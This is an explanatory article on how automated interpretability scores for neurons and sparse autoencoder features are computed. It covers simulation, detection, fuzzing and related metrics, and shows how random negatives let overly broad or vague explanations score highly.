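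Automation made it practical to score large random samples of features, but it replaced human raters. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgment. They also ran automated tests, and the results agreed with Jermyn's ratings. In one test, Claude used an explanation of a feature or neuron to predict whether it promotes a given token. The predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance. But the human ratings and automated tests agreed about the gap between features and neurons, which is very large. Researchers now use automated scores to rank SAE designs, where the differences are much smaller and nobody has a comparable set of human ratings to check the scores against.

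## How are the automated scores computed?

Most automated interpretability scores are based on a method that OpenAI researchers published in May 2023. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then to test the explanations. Researchers have since changed the test texts, the scorer's task and the formula, so a score of 0.8 in one paper can mean something quite different from 0.8 in another.

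### Simulation, the original method

Bills and colleagues first ran GPT-2 XL over tens of thousands of passages and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they then gave GPT-4 passages with very strong activations, along with the activation values, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. They used strong examples because these worked better than random ones, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024).

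GPT-4 then acted as a simulator. It received the explanation and a passage without the activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the true activations:

r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √( Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² × Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)² )

Here aₜ is the true activation on token t, sₜ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

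Suppose the true activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 4, 0 and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. The averages are 2 and 1.67. The numerator is 60 and the two sums in the denominator are 56 and 83.3, so r = 60 / √(56 × 83.3), or about 0.88. The score is high even though the simulator missed one of the two tokens on which the neuron was active. Pearson correlation gives the largest values most of the weight, so detecting the 8 offsets much of the error from missing the 4. It also ignores scale, so predictions of 0, 0, 10, 0, 5, 0 would score a perfect 1.

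The score depends heavily on which passages are used in the test. Many neurons are rarely active, so a few random passages may contain hardly any activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which use a mix of random passages and some of those that activate the neuron most strongly. Scores on random passages alone were generally quite low, and the top-and-random scores were higher. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) notes that in the data OpenAI released, each neuron's file lists the five strongest passages first.

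Of the 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 (about one in 300) had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI wrote that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. It described a score of 0.8 as meaning that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour, which is fair because the score is much less informative about weaker activations. Even on the test passages, a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variation in activations unexplained (1 − 0.8²).

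A score can be low because the neuron has no short description, because the explainer missed the pattern, or because the simulator applied a good explanation badly. All three probably played a part. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote, and Atkinson and Feucht report that the simulator also performed worse than humans. Scores dropped sharply when the researchers tried to explain larger models.

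One experiment suggests that the low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves. Bills and colleagues started from random directions in layer 10 and alternated between explaining a direction and adjusting it so that its activations correlated better with the simulator's predictions. The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But the search selected directions for their scores, so it shows only that easily explained directions exist, not that the model uses them.

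An explanation might also help GPT-4 predict activations through wording that means little to people. The team checked this by asking people which explanations they preferred, and people tended to prefer the higher-scoring ones.

OpenAI's announcement lists other limits. A short explanation cannot fully describe a neuron with many meanings, or one that represents a concept people have no word for. The method also considers only the text that activates a neuron, and ignores the neuron's effects. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might cause the model to capitalise the next word, or it might count sentences. And because an explanation describes a correlation, even a high-scoring one could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Bills and colleagues also tested explanations more directly, by replacing the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measuring how much the model's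 predictions changed. This took a lot of computation, so they mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

### A different test for sparse features

When Bricken and colleagues applied simulation to SAE features, they changed the mix of test passages. Features are active much more rarely than most neurons, which makes top-and-random scoring easier than it looks. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a thousand, and the test has five top passages and five random ones of 64 tokens each. The random passages contain 320 tokens in total, so the feature is active on an average of about 0.3 tokens across all five. So almost all the activations in the test come from the top passages. Bricken and colleagues point out that such a test mainly measures whether the scorer can tell a feature's large activations from zero.

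They wanted the weaker activations to count as well. For each feature, Claude first read 49 examples and wrote an explanation. In a new conversation, it then predicted activations on a scale from 0 to 9 for 60 other examples of nine tokens each, or 540 tokens in all. The test examples were:

- 6 from the strongest activation interval;
- 24 from the weaker intervals;
- 10 chosen at random;
- 20 in which the feature's strongest tokens appear in other contexts.

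The last group makes the test considerably harder because most of its examples are hard negatives, which are non-activating texts that closely resemble activating ones. If a feature is active on "the" in texts about machine learning, the hard negatives contain "the" in other kinds of text, and an explanation that mentions only the word will lead the scorer to wrongly predict that the feature is active there.

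Bricken and colleagues also replaced Pearson correlation with Spearman correlation, which uses the same formula on ranks instead of raw values. The smallest value gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and tied values share their average rank. In the six-token example, this lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.77, because missing the 4 now means misranking the second-highest token, and the size of the 8 no longer matters. The team found almost identical results with Pearson correlation, so the new mix of examples was probably the more important change.

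This mix overrepresents text where the feature is active, which makes up half the examples but far less of ordinary text. The team tried to correct for this by weighting each token. A token from a random example counted as 1, and a token from an activation interval counted as the feature's density multiplied by the share of the feature's activations that fall in that interval. For a feature with a density of 0.001 and an interval that holds a tenth of its activations, the weight is 0.0001. Nearly all the weight therefore went to random examples, where the feature is almost never active, so a scorer could do well by almost always predicting zero. Explanations that allowed even a few false alarms scored very badly.

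A representative sample contains too few activations to test an explanation, but a sample with enough activations exaggerates how common they are. Bricken and colleagues used the unweighted scores for their main results. Those scores are useful for comparing features with neurons on the same kind of test, but they don't measure how well an explanation predicts activations in ordinary text.

### Detection and fuzzing

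Simulation involves predicting an activation for every token, which is slow and may be more detail than is necessary for a sparse feature. Paulo and colleagues argue that a feature is off so often that most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it is on at all. They therefore treat an explanation as a classifier, which should separate texts that activate the feature from texts that do not.

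In detection, the scorer receives an explanation and a few short texts, and labels each text 1 if it fits the explanation or 0 if it doesn't. It doesn't have to find the token on which the feature is active. EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, described an early version in July 2024 that used 70 texts per feature. Fifty activated the feature, five from each decile of activation strength, and 20 were random texts that did not. The scorer received five texts at a time.

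In fuzzing, some tokens in the texts are also marked, and the scorer judges whether the explanation describes the marked tokens. EleutherAI again used 70 texts, all of which activated the feature. In 50, the marked tokens were the ones where the feature was active, and in the other 20, they were randomly chosen tokens where it was inactive. Neuronpedia describes a different version, in which the wrong examples are non-activating texts with random tokens marked. A scorer can then reject a wrong example by its topic, without considering which tokens are marked.

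The usual score for both tasks is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × ( TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP) )

TP is the number of positive items that the scorer accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of negative items that it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. The positive items are the activating texts in detection and the correctly marked texts in fuzzing. Suppose that the scorer accepts 40 of 50 positive items and rejects 10 of 20 negative ones. Its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.65, and its ordinary accuracy is 50 / 70, or 0.71. A scorer that accepted everything, without using the explanation, would have the same ordinary accuracy but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

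SAEBench uses a small version of detection but reports ordinary accuracy instead of balanced accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues give the scorer, GPT-4o mini, 14 texts per feature: two of the strongest, two sampled with probability proportional to activation, and ten random ones. If none of the random texts activates the feature, a scorer that always answers "none" gets 10 / 14, or 0.71. A SAEBench score of 0.75 is therefore only slightly better than always answering "none", whereas a balanced accuracy of 0.75 is halfway between chance (0.5) and a perfect score (1).

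The choice of negative items also matters because random texts are usually about something else, so a scorer can reject them even with an explanation that is much too broad. Fuzzing could be stricter because it can mark the wrong words in a text that activates the feature. But EleutherAI looked at the answers in 2024 and found that fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples". It suggested that the task might be too hard for the scorer.

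### Similarity, ratings and purity

Embedding scoring does not ask a language model to answer questions. A small model converts the explanation and each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity between the two lists serves as a prediction of whether the text activates the feature. These similarities have no natural cut-off between yes and no, so Paulo and colleagues use AUROC, which compares every activating text with every non-activating one:

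AUROC = (pairs in which the activating text has the higher value + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

If three activating texts have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two non-activating texts have 0.5 and 0.2, then the activating text has the higher similarity in five of the six pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Surprisal scoring also uses AUROC, but the value for each text comes from a language model's next-token predictions. This value is how much more probable the text is after the explanation than after a fixed dummy explanation, "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation should raise the probability of activating texts more than that of other texts.

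In rubric rating, the scorer rates how well a text fits the explanation on a short scale. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, Claude 3 Opus used a scale from 0 to 3. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude only texts that activated the feature, so the ratings cannot show whether the feature misses other texts that fit the explanation. They say they found this harder to measure.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, turned such ratings into several scores. A language model rates texts from 0 (the concept is absent) to 2 (it is clearly present), and the researchers discard the texts rated 1. They then rank the remaining texts by the feature's activation. Purity measures how far the concept texts are concentrated at the top of that ranking:

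purity = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

At position j, pⱼ is the share of texts so far that contain the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all concept texts that have appeared so far. Suppose that five texts, ranked from strongest to weakest activation, are concept, other, concept, other, other. The first concept text adds ½ × 1 and the second adds ½ × ⅔, so purity is 0.83. Purity uses the activations to predict whether the concept is present, whereas detection uses the explanation to predict the activations. In a large sample, a feature unrelated to the concept would have a purity about equal to the share of concept texts, rather than a fixed 0.5, so the same purity is more impressive when those texts are rare.

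Responsiveness, another of the FADE scores, uses the same rated texts and equals |2 × AUROC − 1|, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Clarity uses the same formula to compare texts that a language model writes from the explanation with random natural texts. Puri and colleagues found a feature labeled "belt" that responds to the phrase "under someone's belt". It had high purity and responsiveness but low clarity, since a model writing about belts will rarely produce the idiom. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which replaces free-form explanations with a structured language, uses the same measures.

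### Costs and agreement

Detection and fuzzing became standard largely because they are cheap. In EleutherAI's setup, simulation took about 24,000 input tokens and 1,600 output tokens for five test texts, while detection or fuzzing took fewer than 800 input tokens and about 12 output tokens. EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, an open model, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

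The low totals seem to be based on only five test texts per feature. At the prices EleutherAI lists for Claude, writing 1.5 million explanations and scoring each on five texts would cost about $8,900, which is close to its estimate. Scoring on all 70 texts would cost up to fourteen times as much. The cost of simulation would rise in the same proportion, so the cheaper methods would keep their advantage.

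Paulo and colleagues later estimated costs for 100 texts per feature. They also computed rank correlations between the scores of 800 explanations, and compared the scores for 81 features with human ratings of how well each explanation fitted at least five texts. The costs below are for Llama 70B, except for embedding, which needs only a small model.

| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
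|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600–18,700 | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The lower price for simulation applies when the scorer predicts all tokens at once. That requires the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens in its prompt, which the companies behind the leading closed models do not provide. The same paper's estimate of $200 per million features covers only the explanations. At these prices, scoring them by fuzzing would cost about $6,800.

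EleutherAI had earlier reported a Pearson correlation of 0.61 between simulation and the average of detection and fuzzing. It called this a sanity check and did not regard simulation as the truth. In the later figures, fuzzing agreed with the human ratings at least as well as simulation did, which supports that caution. However, with only 81 features, the differences between the top three scores could be due to chance.

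The moderate correlation between simulation and detection makes sense, because an explanation can identify the right tokens but the wrong texts. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose explanation mentions verbs that connect a subject with further details, often in formal or descriptive writing. The explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised the marked verbs, such as "is" in "this is technically correct syntax". On detection it scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, because verbs like these appear in almost any text. Another feature responds to certain parts of web addresses. Its explanation, which mentions addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which parts of the address activate the feature. Both explanations would look excellent in a paper that reported only fuzzing, so Paulo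 and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

### Scoring without held-out examples

All the prediction tests described so far can show that an explanation is wrong, especially if the test texts are held out, meaning the explainer hasn't seen them. Bricken and colleagues used held-out texts, and so does SAEBench. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes SAEBench's explainer as reading 15 texts and its scorer as judging 14 others. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for explaining neurons with several meanings, also scores an explanation by how well it predicts activations on held-out data.

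Some recent work skips this step. In *ScopeSAE* (October 2026), Zeng, Fu and colleagues propose an SAE that reads each token from the layer that matters most for the model's next prediction. To compare its features with those of other SAEs, they kept features with an activation above 15 and at least four active contexts, then randomly sampled 100 for each SAE design. They gave GPT-4o each feature's top-activating contexts, with the activating token and its activation. In a single reply, GPT-4o returned a one-sentence description, a category and a score from 1 to 5.

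A score of 5 means the examples show a clear pattern without exceptions, a 4 allows one or two exceptions, and a 1 means there is no discernible pattern. ScopeSAE averaged 4.44, compared with 4.25, 4.16 and 4.15 for three other designs. Zeng and colleagues describe this kind of evaluation as standard practice in SAE research.

The score does not measure whether the description predicts the feature's activity on new texts, because the description and the score rest on the same few examples. Suppose that a feature responds to the word "bank" in any sense, but all its top contexts happen to come from articles about finance. GPT-4o could describe it as "references to finance", find no exceptions and give it a 5. In a detection test with fresh texts from the whole range of activations, some would be about river banks, and the scorer would wrongly reject them because the description says "finance".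 The scorer would also wrongly accept texts about finance that don't contain the word "bank", where the feature is inactive. ScopeSAE's protocol includes neither kind of text.

This leaves a rating of how consistent a feature's strongest examples look. Such a rating is useful, but in the BERT study the top sentences for random directions shared a pattern about as often as those for neurons. A consistent pattern also may not be meaningful, since one of the four categories covers punctuation, numbers, function words and noise, and a feature in it can still score 5. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) also tests consistency, but with a task that has a right answer, in which the judge has to spot the one text that does not belong.

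Zeng and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with those of human annotators on 100 features. The scores were identical for 91, and the largest gap was two points, which occurred for only two features. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applies the rubric much as people do. But the annotators used the same prompt and rubric, so they could make the same mistake about "bank".

At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fuzzing 100 features on 100 texts each would cost about six dollars, so cost cannot be the reason for leaving out a prediction test here.

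## Do the scores reward vague explanations?

An explanation that is far too broad can get a perfect score, even when the scorer judges new texts. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), an OpenAI paper, gives an example from the company's earlier work on neurons. One neuron is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covers every "stop" still gets a high simulation score.

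EleutherAI uses a similar example to distinguish recall from precision. An explanation's recall is the share of the feature's activations that it covers. Its precision is the share of the text it covers that activates the feature. "The word 'stop'" has high recall and low precision. If the feature is active on "stop" after both "don't" and "won't", then "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but misses some activations. EleutherAI describes simulation, detection and fuzzing as "biased toward recall", meaning that the scores fall when an explanation misses activations but hardly fall when it covers too much.

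### Why random texts rarely expose a broad explanation

Suppose a collection has 500,000 short passages and "stop" appears in 1,000 of them. A feature is active only in the 100 passages where "don't" comes just before "stop", and its explanation is "the word 'stop'". The explanation covers all 100 activating passages, so its recall is 100%, but it also covers 900 others, so its precision is 10%.

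A detection test with 20 activating passages and 20 random non-activating ones will usually miss this. The scorer accepts the 20 activating passages because they contain "stop". The random ones probably don't contain the word, so the scorer rejects them all:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (20/20 + 20/20) = 1.0

The correct explanation, "'stop' after 'don't'", gets the same score.

The chance that at least one of the 20 random passages contains "stop" is about 3.5%, and a single false alarm lowers the score only to 0.975. A larger random sample doesn't help much. Even if the scorer judged every non-activating passage in the collection, it would wrongly accept 900 out of 499,900, and balanced accuracy would be 0.999. Balanced accuracy stays high because it compares the false alarms with all 499,900 non-activating passages, rather than with the 100 correct hits, as precision does.

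Now replace the random passages with 20 hard negatives, which contain "stop" without "don't" before it. The scorer accepts all 40 passages:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (20/20 + 0/20) = 0.5

That is no better than guessing, while the correct explanation still gets 1.0.

Most SAE features are rare enough for this to matter. Paulo and colleagues report that most are active on less than 0.1% of the text they used. They conclude that random non-activating passages cannot show whether a feature responds to a token in general or only in a specific context, because those passages are unlikely to contain the token. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become rarer and more specific.

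Simulation has the same weakness when the test consists of strong examples and random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is wrongly explained as "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used five top passages and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so the explanation will nearly always look perfect on those passages. The real chance of catching the mistake is probably higher, because simulation covers every token and the top passages, which mention 2000, may well mention 2001 too.

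### Which formulas respond to a broad label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures of agreement between an explanation and a neuron. They start with a neuron that is active on pets and six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" covers all six, so it has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5. "Dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67. Neither measure alone singles out "pet", but intersection over union (IoU) does. IoU is the number of images that the label covers and that also activate the neuron, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

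Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. They took neurons from image and language models, each with a known or best-matching concept and labels showing which inputs contain it. In the Missing Labels Test, they randomly removed half of these labels, as if the explanation were too narrow. In the Extra Labels Test, they added labels to random inputs until there were twice as many, as if it were too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. A measure passed if its score dropped by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons. It also had to pass on simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly.

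The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score dropped. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR / (P + R).

| Measure | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fails |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| Pearson correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
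| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Pearson correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |

Detection, fuzzing and embedding are usually scored with balanced accuracy or AUROC, and both fail to penalize labels that are too broad. Most of these failures happen because the feature is rarely active. For simulated neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall dropped clearly when the labels were broadened to cover twice as many inputs. For rarer neurons, the drop in balanced accuracy and AUROC approaches zero, and SAE features are usually active on far less than 10% of inputs.

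Extra labels on random inputs are not a very realistic mistake, since a real explainer is more likely to write "animal" than to write "pet" and add unrelated images. But Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. They describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable measure.

A better formula would not solve the problem by itself, because the score also depends on which passages are sampled. In the "stop" example, F1 over the whole collection is 0.18, and the correlation between the explanation's coverage and the feature's activity is 0.32, so either measure would show that the explanation is too broad. But on 20 activating and 20 random passages, F1 would be 1.0, just like balanced accuracy, because the sample contains no false alarms. The two correlation rows in the table also differ only in the sample.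 A measure that had passed both tests failed when half of the inputs were among those that activated a neuron most strongly.

The sample also made a large difference when Oikarinen and colleagues checked how well each measure ranks correct explanations above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation averaged 0.88 on uniform samples and 0.66 on top-and-random samples. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.80.

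They also place Anthropic's 2023 simulation test in the failing group. Their version used 25 of the strongest inputs and 25 random ones. Anthropic's original also included hard negatives, so it is probably less weak than their result suggests.

### An audit of the best-scoring explanations

Huang and colleagues also checked how accurate OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations were. They randomly chose 300 GPT-2 XL neurons from those with a score of at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such neurons, while OpenAI reported just over 1,000.

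The team built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, and each one went into a sentence. If the neuron was inactive on the word, the explanation covered too much. For the second set, the team searched a large text collection for words on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them. If it didn't, the explanation had missed an activation. The team checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. GPT-3.5 is poor at judging spelling, so the team used simple programs for explanations about letters.

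The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. F1 was 0.00 when the team paired explanations with random neurons, so the explanations do contain information about their neurons. But the neurons were inactive on about a third of the words that their explanations cover. For example, a neuron explained as "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on 1959 but not on 2003, and one explained as "days of the week" was active on Wednesday but not on Thursday.

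The recall figure shows that the explanations also missed half of the activations, so they weren't simply too broad. They probably missed so many because OpenAI's method explains and tests a neuron mainly on its strongest examples, whereas Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. The precision figure gives each word on GPT-3.5's list equal weight, so it doesn't estimate how often the explanation would be wrong in ordinary text.

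Among these 300 neurons, the correlation between OpenAI's score and F1 was −0.1. So a score of 0.95 was no better a sign of accuracy than one of 0.8. But all 300 scores lie in this narrow range, so the result may not hold for larger differences, such as between 0.2 and 0.9.

The second part of the audit tested whether the model uses the neurons in the way their explanations suggest. For example, the researchers give the model "The year after 2023 is" but replace a neuron's activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the model should output 2001. Huang and colleagues ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which about 80,000 of the explanations mention. They swapped activations for groups of neurons, which they chose by the score of an explanation that mentions the concept, at random, or by how closely the neurons'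 activity tracked the relevant words.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation score changed the answers about as often as random ones, and they did better only for numbers. Neurons chosen by their measured activity did far better than both, so the relevant neurons existed, but the explanations identified them poorly. The team found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

Broad explanations may be part of the reason for this failure. Huang and colleagues point out that "numerical values" could fit both an early neuron that detects numbers and a later one that compares them, and swapping the early kind would do little in a task that depends on the later kind. But even a neuron that responds to exactly the right words can have little effect if the model spreads the information over hundreds of neurons, so the failure doesn't prove that the explanations were too broad.

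### Vague labels, broad features and patchy features

"The word 'stop'" is too broad, but anyone can tell which texts it covers. Many explanations are vaguer. More than 30% of OpenAI's neuron explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues ask whether this covers all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. Another explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", may or may not include question marks. When the non-activating texts are random, a scorer can interpret "related food items" generously without making many mistakes, because few of those texts will mention pasta or mozzarella.

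A broad explanation can also be correct. If a feature is active on every "stop", then "the word 'stop'" has a precision of 100%, and there are no hard negatives to find. The climate change label is much too narrow for the feature that Ronge and colleagues found active on more than 96% of tokens. An accurate description would have to be extremely broad, and a low score would then be due more to the feature than to the explainer.

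The feature itself can also be patchy. It may respond to some texts about a subject and not to others, with no difference that a person can see. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such features by measuring sensitivity, the share of new texts similar to a feature's activating examples that also activate it. If the new texts were written from an explanation, the feature could stay inactive either because the explanation was bad or because the feature was patchy. Tian and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples of each feature instead of an explanation, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature.

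In an early version, they also included the automatic explanation in the prompt, and the new texts activated the features less often. After reading samples, the team attributed this to explanations that were sometimes too general. This is some direct evidence that vague explanations do harm in practice.

They tested 2,061 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, and most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of their ten new texts, including 23 (2%) that were active on at most a fifth. With so few texts per feature, chance may explain some of the 82. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would be active on five or fewer texts about 15% of the time, but on two or fewer only about 0.2% of the time, so chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23.

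Some of the texts GPT-4.1-mini wrote failed to activate a feature, probably because the feature is patchy and not because the texts were poor imitations. Human annotators compared texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated.

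Some features had the opposite mismatch, with high sensitivity but low scores. Tian and colleagues inspected these features and found that most looked interpretable, and they attribute the low scores to noise in the automated scoring. The correlation between score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

Random non-activating texts make patchy features hard to detect for the same reason that they hide broad explanations. If a feature is active on a fifth of all texts about watermelons, "watermelons" covers every activating example, and random texts are about other things. To tell a patchy feature from a broad explanation, a researcher can collect many texts that fit the explanation and compare those that activate the feature with those that don't. If the inactive texts lack something a person can name, such as "don't" before "stop", the explanation needs to be narrower. If the two groups look alike,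 rewriting the explanation won't help.

One cause of patchiness, called feature absorption, falls between these cases. When a dictionary has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, training can lead the mathematics feature to stay inactive whenever the algebra feature is active, because this keeps the number of active features low. An accurate explanation of the mathematics feature would then be "mathematics except algebra", which few explainers would write.

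Patchiness also seems to increase with dictionary size. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those of about a million. These averages cover only features that had at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens and usually stayed active when the team shortened those examples. In the million-feature dictionaries, 79% of features failed these requirements, so the figures describe only a minority of features, which are fairly common and simple.

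### What hard negatives change

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) scored the same explanations with random and with hard negatives. They trained SAEs on eight models and sampled 100 active features from each. One language model wrote the explanations, and another judged up to 50 activating passages and 50 non-activating ones per feature. They used Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B in both roles. The hard negatives were passages in which the feature was inactive but another feature with a similar direction was active. The table shows the average AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5.

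| Model | Random negatives, Qwen explains | Hard negatives, Qwen explains | Random negatives, Mistral explains | Hard negatives, Mistral explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
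| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

Hard negatives lowered every score. The average fell from 0.79 to 0.68 with Qwen explaining and from 0.76 to 0.68 with Mistral explaining, a loss of between 30% and 40% of the advantage over guessing. The explanations still distinguished similar contexts better than chance, unlike "the word 'stop'" in the example.

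Hard negatives also changed the comparison between models. When Qwen wrote the explanations, Gemma-2-9B's features scored 0.08 higher than GPT-2's on random negatives, but slightly lower on hard ones. The hard negatives come from similar features in the same dictionary. Gemma's dictionary has 14,336 features and GPT-2's has 3,072, so Gemma's features probably have closer neighbours, which would make its test harder. The similar scores on hard negatives therefore don't show that the two sets of explanations are equally good.

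The choice of negatives can affect whether a new SAE design seems to help. Delisle and Tan propose removing the direction along which a model's activations vary most before training the SAE. They tested this on the 100 features that most harm the model's predictions when set to zero. For Qwen-2.5-7B, with Mistral explaining, their method raised the AUROC from 0.586 to 0.699 on random negatives but lowered it slightly on hard negatives, from 0.625 to 0.621. When the two language models swapped roles, the method helped on both kinds. In the first setup, the AUROC without the method was higher on hard negatives than on random ones, so the hard negatives were easier for these features. A similar direction does not guarantee that a passage resembles the activating texts in the way that matters for the explanation.

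### Other remedies

When EleutherAI tried negatives from neighbouring features in 2024, balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to roughly chance. However, similar features are often active on the same texts, and the team had not removed those texts. Some of the negatives may therefore have activated the feature, in which case the scorer was right to accept them.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) proposes a stricter version of the comparison. For a feature f and a similar feature g, the scorer sees one text that activates only f and another that activates only g, which avoids the problem of texts that activate both. The scorer should rate the first text as the better match for f's explanation. If the explanation fits both features equally well, the scorer will be right about half the time. McCann estimates that using eight similar features,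 with four pairs of texts for each, would take about 32 times as much compute as a single detection score, and has not yet tried the method on real explanations.

McCann's evidence for the problem comes from labels that people wrote for 722 features of two models. There were only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" appeared on 101 features. The annotators sometimes recorded details in their notes that this label omits, such as that a feature is limited to "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts". But the 101 features are spread over two models and 18 layers, and a model may well represent plural nouns in several layers. A shared label is a problem mainly when someone has to choose between features in the same dictionary.

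McCann also suggests dividing a detection score by the number of features that share the explanation. This takes little compute, but it would reduce a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to 0.009 even if the explanation were accurate. Rewording the explanation as "nouns in the plural" would restore the full score.

Balanced accuracy doesn't measure precision, even with good hard negatives. In the "stop" example, the score on hard negatives is 0.5 when the feature is active in 100 of the 1,000 "stop" passages, and would still be 0.5 if it were active in 900, even though the explanation would then be nearly right. The hard negatives also have to look like the activating items in every other respect, or a scorer can exploit the way the items are built. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examines this separate problem.

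Reporting precision and recall separately would be more informative. This is easy if a program can apply the explanation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* uses explanations made of token patterns with wildcards, so a program can find every match in a text collection and count how many activate the feature. However, such patterns can't express most of what an English sentence can.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an informal check for overly broad explanations. The researchers had language models turn some of their feature explanations into search patterns, then measured the patterns' precision and recall. About half of the features had nearly perfect explanations, with an F1 of at least 99.5%, and the other half had explanations that were too broad to varying degrees. Features that a search pattern can describe are probably among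 the simpler ones, so the share may be different for other features.

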